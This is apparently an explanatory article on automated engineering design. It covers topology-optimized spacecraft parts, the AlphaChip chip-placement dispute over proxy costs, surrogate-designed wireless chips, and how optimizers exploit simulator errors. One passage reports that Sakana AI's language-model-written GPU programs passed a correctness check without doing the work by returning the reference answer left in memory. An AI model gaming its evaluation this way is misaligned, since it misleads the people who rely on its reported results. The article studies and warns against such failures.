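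The best-documented example is a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg assembly that steers light from the telescope. The bracket had to survive accelerations of 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways when a parachute opened, and its lowest natural frequency (the slowest rate at which it vibrates freely) had to be above 100 Hz. Its target mass was 0.2 kg.

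McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, compared designs by two expert engineers with designs from commercial software built on topology optimization. The experts spent two days on four versions. Their third reached 240 Hz per kilogram, and the fourth met the requirements but was impractical to make. An engineer took about half an hour to enter the requirements into the software, which ran for about an hour. It produced one design for milling, at 740 Hz per kilogram, and one for printing, at 885. Their peak stresses were seven and nine times lower than in the human design. The margins are large, but the comparison covered one part and one pair of engineers, and the developer of the new process ran it.

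In tests, the simulator predicted the brackets' natural frequencies much more accurately than their strength. Goddard had four versions built, two milled and two printed, and shook three of them on a vibration table. Their lowest natural frequencies were within 3% of the predictions. The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% above the predicted ones, so the errors in strength were on the safe side, but the simulator also wrongly predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one. McClelland suggests that the analysis relied too much on the stress at a single point, and that the property values for the printed metals, which came from manufacturers' data sheets, were less accurate than those for the milled aluminium.

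McClelland concludes that the process adds no risk, partly because engineers can check the parts with their usual analysis, inspection and tests. The EXCITE results support this for stiffness under known loads. Goddard applied the process to 20 other parts, and those it vibration-tested also vibrated as predicted and survived their required loads. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) listed Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return among the missions planning to use such parts. *Text-to-Spaceship* (McClelland, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan in which engineers would state requirements in ordinary language and automated tools would handle design, analysis and manufacturing.

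Airbus took a related approach to a cabin partition for the A320 that separates the seats from the rear galley and holds a folding crew seat. Its algorithms imitated cell structure and bone growth. Airbus Group (2016) put the weight saving at 30 kg, or 45%, and said that the partition had passed a first phase of tests. Aerospace Testing International gives 25 kg and reports that the partition consisted of 122 printed parts. Aircraft Interiors International describes a version with fibre-composite panels that Airbus has since installed. To be approved, the structure had to withstand 16 g in the direction of flight and carry add-on parts in varying positions.

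### Qualifying printed parts

3D printing can make hollow, bone-like shapes that no milling machine could cut, but it gives engineers more to verify. A drawing doesn't determine the strength of printed metal, because the machine creates the material and the shape together. NASA's standard for printed spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030 (NASA, 2021), therefore sets rules for the process as well as the part. A companion standard, revalidated in January (NASA, 2026), requires engineers to qualify the process on each machine, as they already do for welding.

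The 2021 standard sorts parts by the consequences of failure. Class A covers parts whose failure could endanger people or end the mission, and Class C covers those whose failure would be a minor inconvenience. Class A parts may not be plastic, serve as fasteners or contain printed threads. Inspectors must examine their whole surface and volume for flaws, because no known controls on the printing process rule out every kind of failure. Manufacturers also print specimens alongside the parts and break the specimens to test the material.

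NASA also scores the risk from a part's shape, and a total of 5 or more counts as high. A part gets 5 points if inspectors can't reliably examine all of it and no adequate load test is possible. It gets 3 if workers can't remove the rough printed surface wherever fatigue matters, and 2 if its walls are too thin. A hollow part with a dense web of struts could easily score 5 or more, so the shapes that benefit most from printing may be the hardest to qualify.

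A proof test loads the finished part beyond what it will meet in service, and can sometimes replace inspection. NASA counts the test as adequate only at points where the test stress exceeds the service stress by a set factor. Engineers therefore need to know how the load spreads through the part to interpret the result. They can calculate this for an optimized part without knowing why the optimizer chose the layout.

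To count as lightly stressed, a metal part must also keep repeated stresses within 80% of the fatigue limit if its surfaces have been smoothed, or 60% if they are still rough from printing. The fatigue limit is the stress below which cracks are unlikely to start within a set number of cycles, at least ten million. NASA assumes that no stress is low enough for printed material to last forever. It also requires loads to be well defined or bounded, but warns that engineers "rarely comprehensively" understand the loads in spaceflight.

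Each part's production plan includes a structural integrity rationale, which brings together the evidence that the part is sound. The rationale can be complete even if nobody can explain why the part has five branches. Some of the evidence is still hard to produce. *NASA's Certification and Qualification Challenges for Additively Manufactured Hardware* lists a probabilistic way to assess damage tolerance among the most critical needs, since engineers must judge how likely a flaw is to grow until the part fails.

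### Generators trained on optimized structures

An ordinary optimizer has to start again whenever a load or support changes. Researchers have therefore trained networks to produce a finished structure directly from the problem. In *Optimize Any Topology*, Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a design in a series of steps, on 2.2 million optimized two-dimensional structures. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the model takes about half a second, compared with 69 seconds for the density method.

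On a standard set of problems with a single load, the network's designs averaged 1.7% more compliance than the optimizer's. On problems with random loads, supports and proportions, 39% of its designs failed, which the paper defines as having more than twice the optimizer's compliance. Ten rounds of ordinary optimization reduced the failure rate to 16%. Generating 64 candidates and keeping the best reduced it to 11.5%.

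Many failures occurred because the network didn't put material exactly where a load or support was. A failed design can look almost the same as a good one, so an experienced engineer may not spot the fault by eye. *Transformer-based Topology Optimization* (Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei, 2025) also checks the generator's output for floating material, which isn't connected to the rest of the part. The density method tends to remove such material because the loads don't deform it. A trained network imitates finished structures without necessarily accounting for what each strut contributes, so an engineer can't assume that every strut in its designs serves a mechanical purpose. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei, 2026) gives the network maps of stress and strain, which ties its output more closely to the physics.

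Engineers can catch these errors quickly, because simulating one finished design takes far less time than the roughly 150 rounds of a full optimization. But simulating the listed loads won't reveal that a load is missing from the list. The training examples came from an optimizer that removed whatever the listed loads didn't need, so a network that imitates them well will leave out the same bracing. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues trained their network only to minimize compliance, and they leave limits on stress and buckling to future work.

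## Chip layouts from reinforcement learning

Google's researchers trained a network by trial and error to arrange the components of computer chips, whereas the networks trained on optimized structures learned by imitating another program's results. Google has used the resulting layouts in its own AI chips, but specialists have argued since 2021 over whether the method beats older ones. Much of the argument concerns a proxy metric, a quickly computed quantity that the program optimizes in place of the one that matters.

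### Floorplanning

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a processor core. A netlist records each block's components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny circuits that perform simple logical operations. A block can contain millions of these and a few hundred macros, which are much larger and are usually memory arrays. Floorplanning means arranging the components on the chip's surface. The macros are the hardest to arrange, because they are rectangles that must not overlap, and the standard cells and wires have to fit around them.

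Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe how human designers place the macros, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the layout, then change it and try again, often for months.

The software reports several measures of quality. Routed wirelength is the total length of the wires once the software has found a path for each one. Slack is the time to spare when a signal reaches its destination, so a late signal has negative slack. If a circuit's clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and only two signals are late, taking 1.5 and 1.4 nanoseconds, the worst negative slack is −0.2 nanoseconds and the total negative slack is −0.3. A chip with negative slack can't run reliably at that clock speed.

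### How the network places macros

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Mirhoseini and colleagues laid a grid over each block, with about 30 rows and columns on average, and had a neural network place the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, the network takes in the netlist, the positions chosen so far and the next macro, and assigns a probability to each grid cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by those probabilities.

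Once all the macros are in place, a separate program positions the standard cells in a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and adds a repulsive force that stops them from piling up. The software then scores the layout:

proxy cost = W + λC + γD

W estimates the wirelength. For each set of points that a wire must connect, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) give an estimate of 3 + 4 = 7. C measures congestion, based on how heavily wires would crowd the busiest tenth of the grid cells, and D measures how densely the components are packed. The weights λ and γ determine how much congestion and density count. The network receives its reward, the negative of the proxy cost, only after placing the last macro.

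The commercial software's full evaluation would be a more accurate reward, but the network needs tens of thousands of examples, so scoring a layout should ideally take only a few milliseconds. The formula does not measure timing itself. Mirhoseini and colleagues included wirelength because it is quick to estimate and correlates with power use and timing.

Before working on a new block, the network was trained on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). This pre-training took 48 hours. Fine-tuning the network on the new block then took up to six hours.

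People can partly explain the layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed the network tends to arrange macros in a ring around the standard cells, which shortens the wires. It also puts macros that handle the same stream of data close together, which improves timing. The researchers offer only a hypothesis about how the network comes to do this.

### Google's evidence

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five TPU blocks that were not in the pre-training set, and compared its layouts with those Google's designers had made by hand. They described the network's layouts as superior or comparable on all key measures. The network's layouts had smaller worst negative slack on all five blocks, and their wires were shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two. Total negative slack was better on two blocks and worse on three. On one of those three, it was 170 nanoseconds, compared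 with 98 for the human layout.

The method also beat RePlAce, an academic placement program whose layouts for three of the blocks were too slow or too congested to use. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, produced layouts with 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the network's. It makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on.

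Google named the method AlphaChip in September 2024. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and says the method was used for three generations of TPU and for Axion, Google's data-centre processor. It also says that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 in the TPU v5e to 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium generation.

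This record shows that the layouts were good enough for chips that Google's business depends on, but not that other methods would have done worse on the same blocks. Goldie and colleagues describe an internal study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google has not published the underlying data, and Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prohibit public comparisons with the commercial programs.

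### The dispute

The first challenge came from inside Google, where the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee and several co-authors had drafted a paper by early 2022 arguing that well-implemented simulated annealing outperformed the network. Google declined to publish the draft and dismissed Chatterjee, who sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged fraud in the research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a Google review committee's finding that the draft's experiments did not support its conclusions, and a Google investigator's sworn statement that the whistleblower had admitted having no evidence of fraud. Chatterjee alleges in court filings that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior co-author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee.

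In 2023, a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, published tests of the code Google had released. The group found that AlphaChip did not outperform existing methods. Kahng, who had helped create RePlAce, had written the commentary that accompanied the original paper in *Nature*. He retracted the commentary that September, saying that new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

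*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) drew on both critical studies. Markov objected that the six-hour figure left out pre-training, that five blocks were too few for such noisy measures, and that Google had withheld the sizes and shapes of the macros. He also argued that Google could not credit the network with better timing, because the proxy cost included no timing analysis and later software steps optimized timing separately.

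Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method as described. They said the group had skipped pre-training, and compared this to testing a Go-playing program that had not been trained on any games of Go. The group had also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped training before the network's results levelled off, and had tested the method on older manufacturing technologies. Goldie and colleagues also said that Markov had failed to disclose that he was a co-author of the draft from inside Google and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

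*Nature* announced in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. A year later, it removed this notice and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting", but Markov says the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published Markov's article, has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating its content and the transparency of its disclosures.

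*Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the magazine asked Google for results on public test circuits and did not get them. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine that nobody could call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published such evidence.

### The San Diego reassessment

The San Diego group then repeated its tests with changes meant to answer Google's objections. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. This time, the group started from the pre-trained network that Google had released, used 256 collecting processes, and trained for twice as many rounds as Google's instructions suggested. It kept to eight graphics processors, the number Google researchers had recommended in 2022, and added test circuits in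 7-nanometre technology.

Cheng and colleagues could check that they were running AlphaChip properly by comparing their results with the proxy costs Google has published for one circuit, a small processor called Ariane. Their AlphaChip runs achieved a lower proxy cost than Google's best, and simulated annealing achieved a lower one still.

The main comparison covered three open-source circuits in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing produced shorter wires than the fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven of these nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six, while AlphaChip had better total negative slack in more than half. On MemPoolGroup, a large circuit, in 7-nanometre technology, AlphaChip beat annealing on both proxy cost (1.063 against 1.139) and total negative slack (−629 against −941 nanoseconds). Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with the larger circuits.

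AlphaChip also needed far more computing than annealing or a commercial program from Cadence. For one processor design, fine-tuning AlphaChip took 64 hours on 8 graphics processors and 576 CPU threads. Annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads, and the Cadence program took 20 minutes on 8 threads.

Some of the new results support Google's side. Pre-training shortened the wires in that same processor by about 30%, so leaving it out in 2023 probably made AlphaChip look worse than it was. On a circuit with 532 macros, training failed unless the network had been pre-trained. The group also partly withdrew one of its earlier criticisms. In 2023, it had found that starting from a placement by commercial software improved AlphaChip's wirelength by up to 10%, but the newer version produced similar results without one.

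The reassessment is strong evidence against a general claim that AlphaChip beats older methods. It is weaker evidence about AlphaChip's performance on TPU blocks, because Google has not released them, so outsiders can't run other programs on them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had reproduced the original results. In 2026, Thomas Andersen, a vice-president at Synopsys, said that attempts to improve core chip-design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not really succeeded, though his company competes with Google's free software.

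### A better score and a slower chip

BlackParrot, the processor in the computing comparison, is another example of how a proxy cost can mislead. It has 220 macros, and Cheng and colleagues laid it out in 45-nanometre technology for a clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds. Commercial software then routed every layout in full. The table lists the results from best to worst proxy cost. Lower proxy cost and wirelength are better, and total negative slack should be as close to zero as possible.

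| Who or what placed the macros | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (million micrometres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3012.8 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1486.5 |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, without pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1203.4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868.0 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −321.9 |

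The annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost. Choosing by proxy cost would have favored AlphaChip's layout over the human one, even though AlphaChip's needed 28% more wire and had more than four times as much total negative slack.

The score went wrong in its density and congestion terms, each of which counted at half weight. On estimated wirelength alone, the human layout did better than AlphaChip's, 0.054 against 0.066, which matched the outcome after routing. AlphaChip's total was lower because the human expert had packed the components more tightly, which the formula penalized heavily. But the commercial software routed both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the crowding never caused the trouble that the penalty was meant to prevent.

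Removing the density and congestion terms would not have fixed the problem. The annealing layout had the same estimated wirelength as the human layout, 0.054, but more than nine times the total negative slack. Timing depends on which wires are long, and total wirelength doesn't show whether the long ones carry the signals with the least time to spare.

To see whether BlackParrot was unusual, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in 7-nanometre technology by proxy cost and by each final measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between proxy cost and routed wirelength was 0.40, which means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. For total negative slack it was 0.09, or about 55% of pairs,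 little better than the 50% expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it covered one circuit in an old technology and included only layouts with low proxy costs. They pointed out that the overall proxy cost still correlated positively with every final measure they were trying to improve, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal. The newer analysis uses a more modern technology, but it still covers one circuit and only layouts with a proxy cost below 1. Excluding high-cost layouts tends to lower the correlation, because a proxy can separate terrible layouts from decent ones more easily than it can rank the decent ones. But a successful search ends among the decent layouts, and the program uses the proxy cost to choose between them.

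Researchers have since looked for better ways to score layouts. *PPAPlace* (2026) compares estimated wirelength with worst negative slack after routing on ten circuits and finds almost no correlation. Slack after global routing, which assigns wires roughly to regions of the chip, has an average correlation of 0.86 with the final slack. The paper therefore uses results from later design stages to train a model that predicts a layout's final quality, so the search needn't run those stages each time.

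*CoEvoP&R* (2026) has language models revise the placement objective in response to routing results. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) derives the reward from layouts by human experts, so nobody has to write the formula by hand. These approaches may bring the search closer to what engineers want. But a learned score is still a proxy, and its users need to check it against fully routed layouts.

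### Sign-off

A poor layout may make a chip slow or power-hungry, and an incorrect one may stop it from working. Chip companies check for errors in a stage called sign-off before they send a design to the factory. *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021) lists the main sign-off checks as timing analysis, design rule checking and a comparison of the layout with the intended circuit.

Static timing analysis adds up the estimated delays along the paths signals can take and compares the totals with the clock period. It doesn't run the circuit on sample inputs, so its coverage doesn't depend on which paths the samples use. Design rule checking compares the drawn shapes with the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires. The connectivity check uses the drawn shapes to determine which components the wires connect, then compares the result with the netlist to find missing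 connections and accidental short circuits.

These checks work the same way whether a person, an annealing program or a neural network placed the macros. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that once the macros and standard cells were in place, Google sent the design to another company for the ordinary later steps of detailed routing and adding the wiring that distributes the clock signal.

One fault in the San Diego tests was unrelated to the placement method. Design rule checking found up to about 200 spacing errors in the 7-nanometre layouts of MemPoolGroup, and every method's layouts had them. Cheng and colleagues traced the errors to a few macro pins beneath an area where wiring was blocked.

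All six BlackParrot layouts would have failed timing analysis at the intended clock period. In the human layout, the latest signal arrived 0.097 nanoseconds too late, so the chip would need a period of about 1.4 nanoseconds. In AlphaChip's layout, it arrived 0.23 nanoseconds too late, so the chip would need about 1.53. Relying on the misleading proxy cost would therefore have produced a slower chip, but the final analysis would still have shown the timing failure, because it calculates the delays without using the proxy cost.

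Sign-off still depends on information that people supply. Timing analysis uses models of how fast components and wires are, and designers can set it to ignore paths they believe don't matter. If they exclude a path by mistake, the software won't report the path even if it is too slow. The connectivity check assumes the netlist is correct, so a layout that matches a faulty netlist will pass.

AlphaChip chooses only where the macros go and can't alter the circuit's logic, so it has little opportunity to introduce a fault of that kind. When a language model rewrites circuit code, its output also needs a check such as equivalence checking, because the rewrite can change the logic.

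## Errors in simulators and how optimization exploits them

AlphaChip's proxy cost was misleading partly because it omitted timing. A simulator calculates the quantity engineers care about, such as an antenna's gain or an amplifier's efficiency, but every simulator has errors. It treats materials as more uniform than they are, divides space into finite cells, and omits effects that its developers thought negligible. Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements of real objects, usually ones that people designed. People tend to reuse familiar shapes, so the next human design will probably resemble those in the comparison, but an optimized design may not. The optimized design was also selected for its high score, which it can get either by being good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

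### The selection effect

Suppose 100 candidate amplifiers would all be 60% efficient if built. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An engineer who simulates one amplifier gets an unbiased prediction. A program that simulates all 100 and keeps the best score picks the one with the largest positive error, because the amplifiers don't differ in anything else. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points, so the simulator rates the chosen amplifier at about 65% when its real efficiency would be 60%.

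| Equally good candidates | Average overrating of the best-scoring one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

A margin that is large enough for a human design may therefore be too small for an optimized one. The two experts who designed NASA's EXCITE bracket by hand produced four versions. If all the candidates are equally good, the chance that the winner is overrated by more than 3σ is about 0.5% with four candidates and nearly 100% with 10,000.

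Real candidates differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, then errors account for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the variation in scores, and for the same share of the winner's lead over the average. The expected overrating is

mσ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where m is the multiple from the table. If quality varies as much as the errors do (τ = σ), the best of 10,000 is overrated by 2.7σ. If quality varies three times as much, the figure is 1.2σ. The effect is therefore strongest late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all about equally good.

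A real simulator makes similar errors on similar designs, so 10,000 variants of one shape count as far fewer than 10,000 independent draws. This reduces the overrating. But it also lets a search increase the error step by step. If each small change makes the error slightly more flattering, a program that keeps every change that improves the score can reach an error far larger than any in a random sample. The table is therefore a rough guide to the overrating, which can be larger than the figures shown.

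Measuring the winning design again removes the bias, because the new measurement wasn't used to choose it. If engineers build 20 designs and report only the best, a smaller bias returns.

### Wireless chips designed with a surrogate model

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described its wireless chips in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. A search guided by surrogate models designed the metal structures that filter, split or radiate radio waves on the chips. Engineers normally build these structures from known elements such as coils and transmission lines. The Princeton method instead divides the area into a grid of tiles and lets each tile be metal or empty, so the results look like QR codes.

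Engineers describe such a structure by its scattering parameters. When a wave enters at one connection, or port, these numbers give the strength and timing at each frequency of the waves that leave through every port. Calculating them for a new pattern requires solving the equations of electromagnetism across the whole structure, which is too slow for a search that needs many thousands of evaluations.

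*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras avoided this delay. They simulated a set of patterns and trained neural networks to predict the simulation results from an image of each pattern. The grids ranged from 10 by 10 tiles, 200 micrometres across, to 25 by 25 tiles, 500 micrometres across. The largest grid allows about 10^188 patterns.

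To find a pattern with the desired behavior, the program generated 4,000 random patterns and had the network predict how each would behave. It selected those closest to the target, altered them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated this. Designing a structure 300 micrometres across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The researchers had a handful of the designs fabricated, and these performed much as predicted.

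The group had already built an amplifier this way. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes a structure designed for frequencies of 30 to 100 GHz (billion cycles per second). The amplifier's maximum output stayed between about 47 and 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 GHz, a slightly narrower range than intended. The method also produces designs that don't work. Sengupta told the magazine The Engineer that "there are pitfalls that still require human designers to correct".

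A surrogate's prediction can go wrong because the network disagrees with the full simulation, or because the full simulation disagrees with the chip.

A seemingly small disagreement between network and simulation can ruin a search. *MOTIF-RF* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used surrogates of different accuracy to design pairs of coupled coils for radio chips. The networks predicted scattering parameters, whose components lie between −1 and 1. With an average error of about 0.01, the search found a design that met its target in the full simulation. With an average error of about 0.04, it failed, and the network's prediction for the chosen design was visibly wrong. The average error over ordinary designs is a poor guide to the error on the one design that a search selects for its score.

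Liang, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design*, found the same pattern in circuit-board layouts. The surrogate's scores correlated only weakly with the full simulator's, especially among the best-scoring layouts and those unlike the training data. Steering the design generator by the surrogate alone brought almost no improvement. The formula above predicts the weak correlation among good layouts, since errors dominate once the true differences are small.

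In a smaller, more successful trial, *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) required each antenna to reflect no more than a tenth of the incoming power at some frequency in its target band. All four designs met the requirement in the full simulation, although for one of them the surrogate and the full simulation differed by 5.5 decibels at the point of least reflection. The paper says its optimizer, which compares results from many starting points, favors candidates that the surrogate predicts reliably, which would be the opposite of the selection effect. Four designs are too few to show whether it does, and the 5.5-decibel error was close to the surrogate's average error of 5.74 decibels on test patterns.

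### From full simulation to measurement

In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) give figures for the other gap, between full simulation and hardware. Their amplifier uses a patterned metal structure to combine the outputs of two identical transistors. They trained a surrogate on data from 77,000 simulated patterns, then ran a search with 4,000 candidates per round for up to 240 rounds, or at most 960,000 evaluations. They simulated two complete versions of the amplifier before building them.

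| Operating point | Simulated efficiency, both versions | Measured, version 1 | Measured, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | above 78% | 74% | 76% |
| About one eighth of full power | above 60% | 55% | 51% |

All four measurements fell short of the simulation. The surrogate didn't cause the shortfall, because these predictions came from the full simulation. We also can't assume that the selection effect caused all of it. The search scored the metal structure on its scattering parameters, but the efficiency also depends on the transistors, which the simulation modeled separately. An amplifier designed by hand might have fallen short too.

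A metal pattern without transistors is easier to predict. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) built a filter on a 13-by-13 grid of tiles and found excellent agreement between simulation and measurement. The filter passed signals up to 7 GHz and cut those above 9.5 GHz to less than a hundredth of their power.

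Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, write that engineers have no established method for finding out why such a pattern missed its target or why its performance shifted after fabrication. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, seven designs that failed their specifications in simulation. The model could change up to twelve tiles in each and see the results of up to five full simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The same simulator supplied the feedback and judged the results, so any error in it could also have made the repairs look better than they were.

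Engineers at the University of Southern California search for chip designs without a surrogate model. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a program by the doctoral student Vinay Chenna, who works with Hossein Hashemi. The program starts from a recognizable shape such as a spiral and randomly adds or removes metal in up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. The search takes days, whereas Chenna estimates that simulating enough examples to train a network for these layered designs would take decades.

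Tower Semiconductor has fabricated chips from these designs, including power amplifiers with an efficiency above 30%. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why the program's designs are better than his own. Dropping the surrogate removes its errors from the search, but the search still judges each change by a simulated score, so it can exploit errors in the full simulator instead.

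### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex also worked without a simulator. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he describes evolving a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be reconnected by software. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

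The task is easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any outside components. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts some 20,000 times as long. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 50 configurations, loaded each one onto the chip, and played ten half-second bursts of the tones in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

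Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. A standard logic simulator includes neither effect. It treats each cell's output as a clean 0 or 1, whereas the evolving circuits had produced waveforms that Thompson said would look absurd to a digital designer.

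Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but it shows only that a design works on the tested chip, at the temperatures and supply voltages used in the test. Thompson's circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C to which it had been exposed during evolution. At 43 °C and 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he moved the winning configuration to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

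Thompson reported no trial on a second chip in the 1996 paper, though he recognized that small differences between chips might upset the circuit. He planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them.

### Faults in the scoring

A search can also exploit a mistake in the equipment or code that computes the score. In a mild case, Thompson's search got stuck on useless circuits that merely copied their input to their output. The plain version of his formula gave these circuits a small positive score because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson fixed this by measuring the effect and adjusting the formula so that such circuits scored zero.

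In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write and repeatedly revise programs for graphics processors. Evaluation code ran each program, compared its output with that of a trusted reference program, and timed it. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers ran some of the winning programs and found that the reported results were wrong. The company acknowledged that a memory fault in its evaluation code had allowed some programs to avoid the correctness check. A program could pass without doing the calculation by returning the reference answer, which was still in memory.

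A fault in the evaluation code has no typical size comparable to σ. It can give a near-perfect score to a program that does no work, so a stricter target won't exclude that program. Engineers can rerun the winning program with separately written evaluation code, which is unlikely to have the same fault. They can also check whether the score is physically possible. For example, a program can't finish sooner than the processor can read the data it needs.

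### Remedies

The simplest remedy for ordinary simulator errors is headroom, a target stricter than the real requirement. Engineers can use the table of overratings to help decide how much they need. The Ames group set its antenna target half a decibel above NASA's requirement. Against an overrating of 3.9σ, this margin is enough only if the simulator's typical error is below about 0.13 decibels. Headroom usually sacrifices some performance, and its size depends on an estimate of σ that may come from designs quite unlike the winner.

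Injected noise, which the Ames group also used, helps filter out designs that score well only by a fluke. It doesn't help when the simulator makes the same error for a design and all its near neighbours, for example because it uses the wrong value for a material property. Thompson's plan for ten chips applied the same idea to physical tests, using real variation instead of simulated noise.

A second simulator can catch errors that noise misses, as long as its own errors are different. Liang and colleagues build one into the search. They use a surrogate to find a direction in which to change a layout, then test one step in that direction with a full simulation. If the step helps enough, the program tries other step sizes in the same direction. If it doesn't, the program tries the reverse direction or random changes, depending on the version of the method. The full simulation results then determine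 which change to keep. Compared with the unguided generator, the method reduced error by up to 21.2% on 250 realistic targets and by up to 19.8% on 50 targets unlike the training data.

A simulator used to choose a design is no longer an independent check on it. If a full simulator picks the best of five equally good candidates, it overrates the winner by about 1.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's error. The final check should therefore come from something the search did not use. Even programs from different companies may not be independent if they take material properties from the same data sheet.

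Physical tests are the most independent check, but engineers can run only a few, and comparing two simulators can help them choose which. Suppose both simulators predict the same loss for a filter at 40 GHz but differ by 3 decibels at 90 GHz. At least one must be wrong at 90 GHz, so a measurement there is sure to expose an error, while one at 40 GHz may not. It is still worth making some measurements where the simulators agree, because they may share an error.

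### When simulation can replace a test

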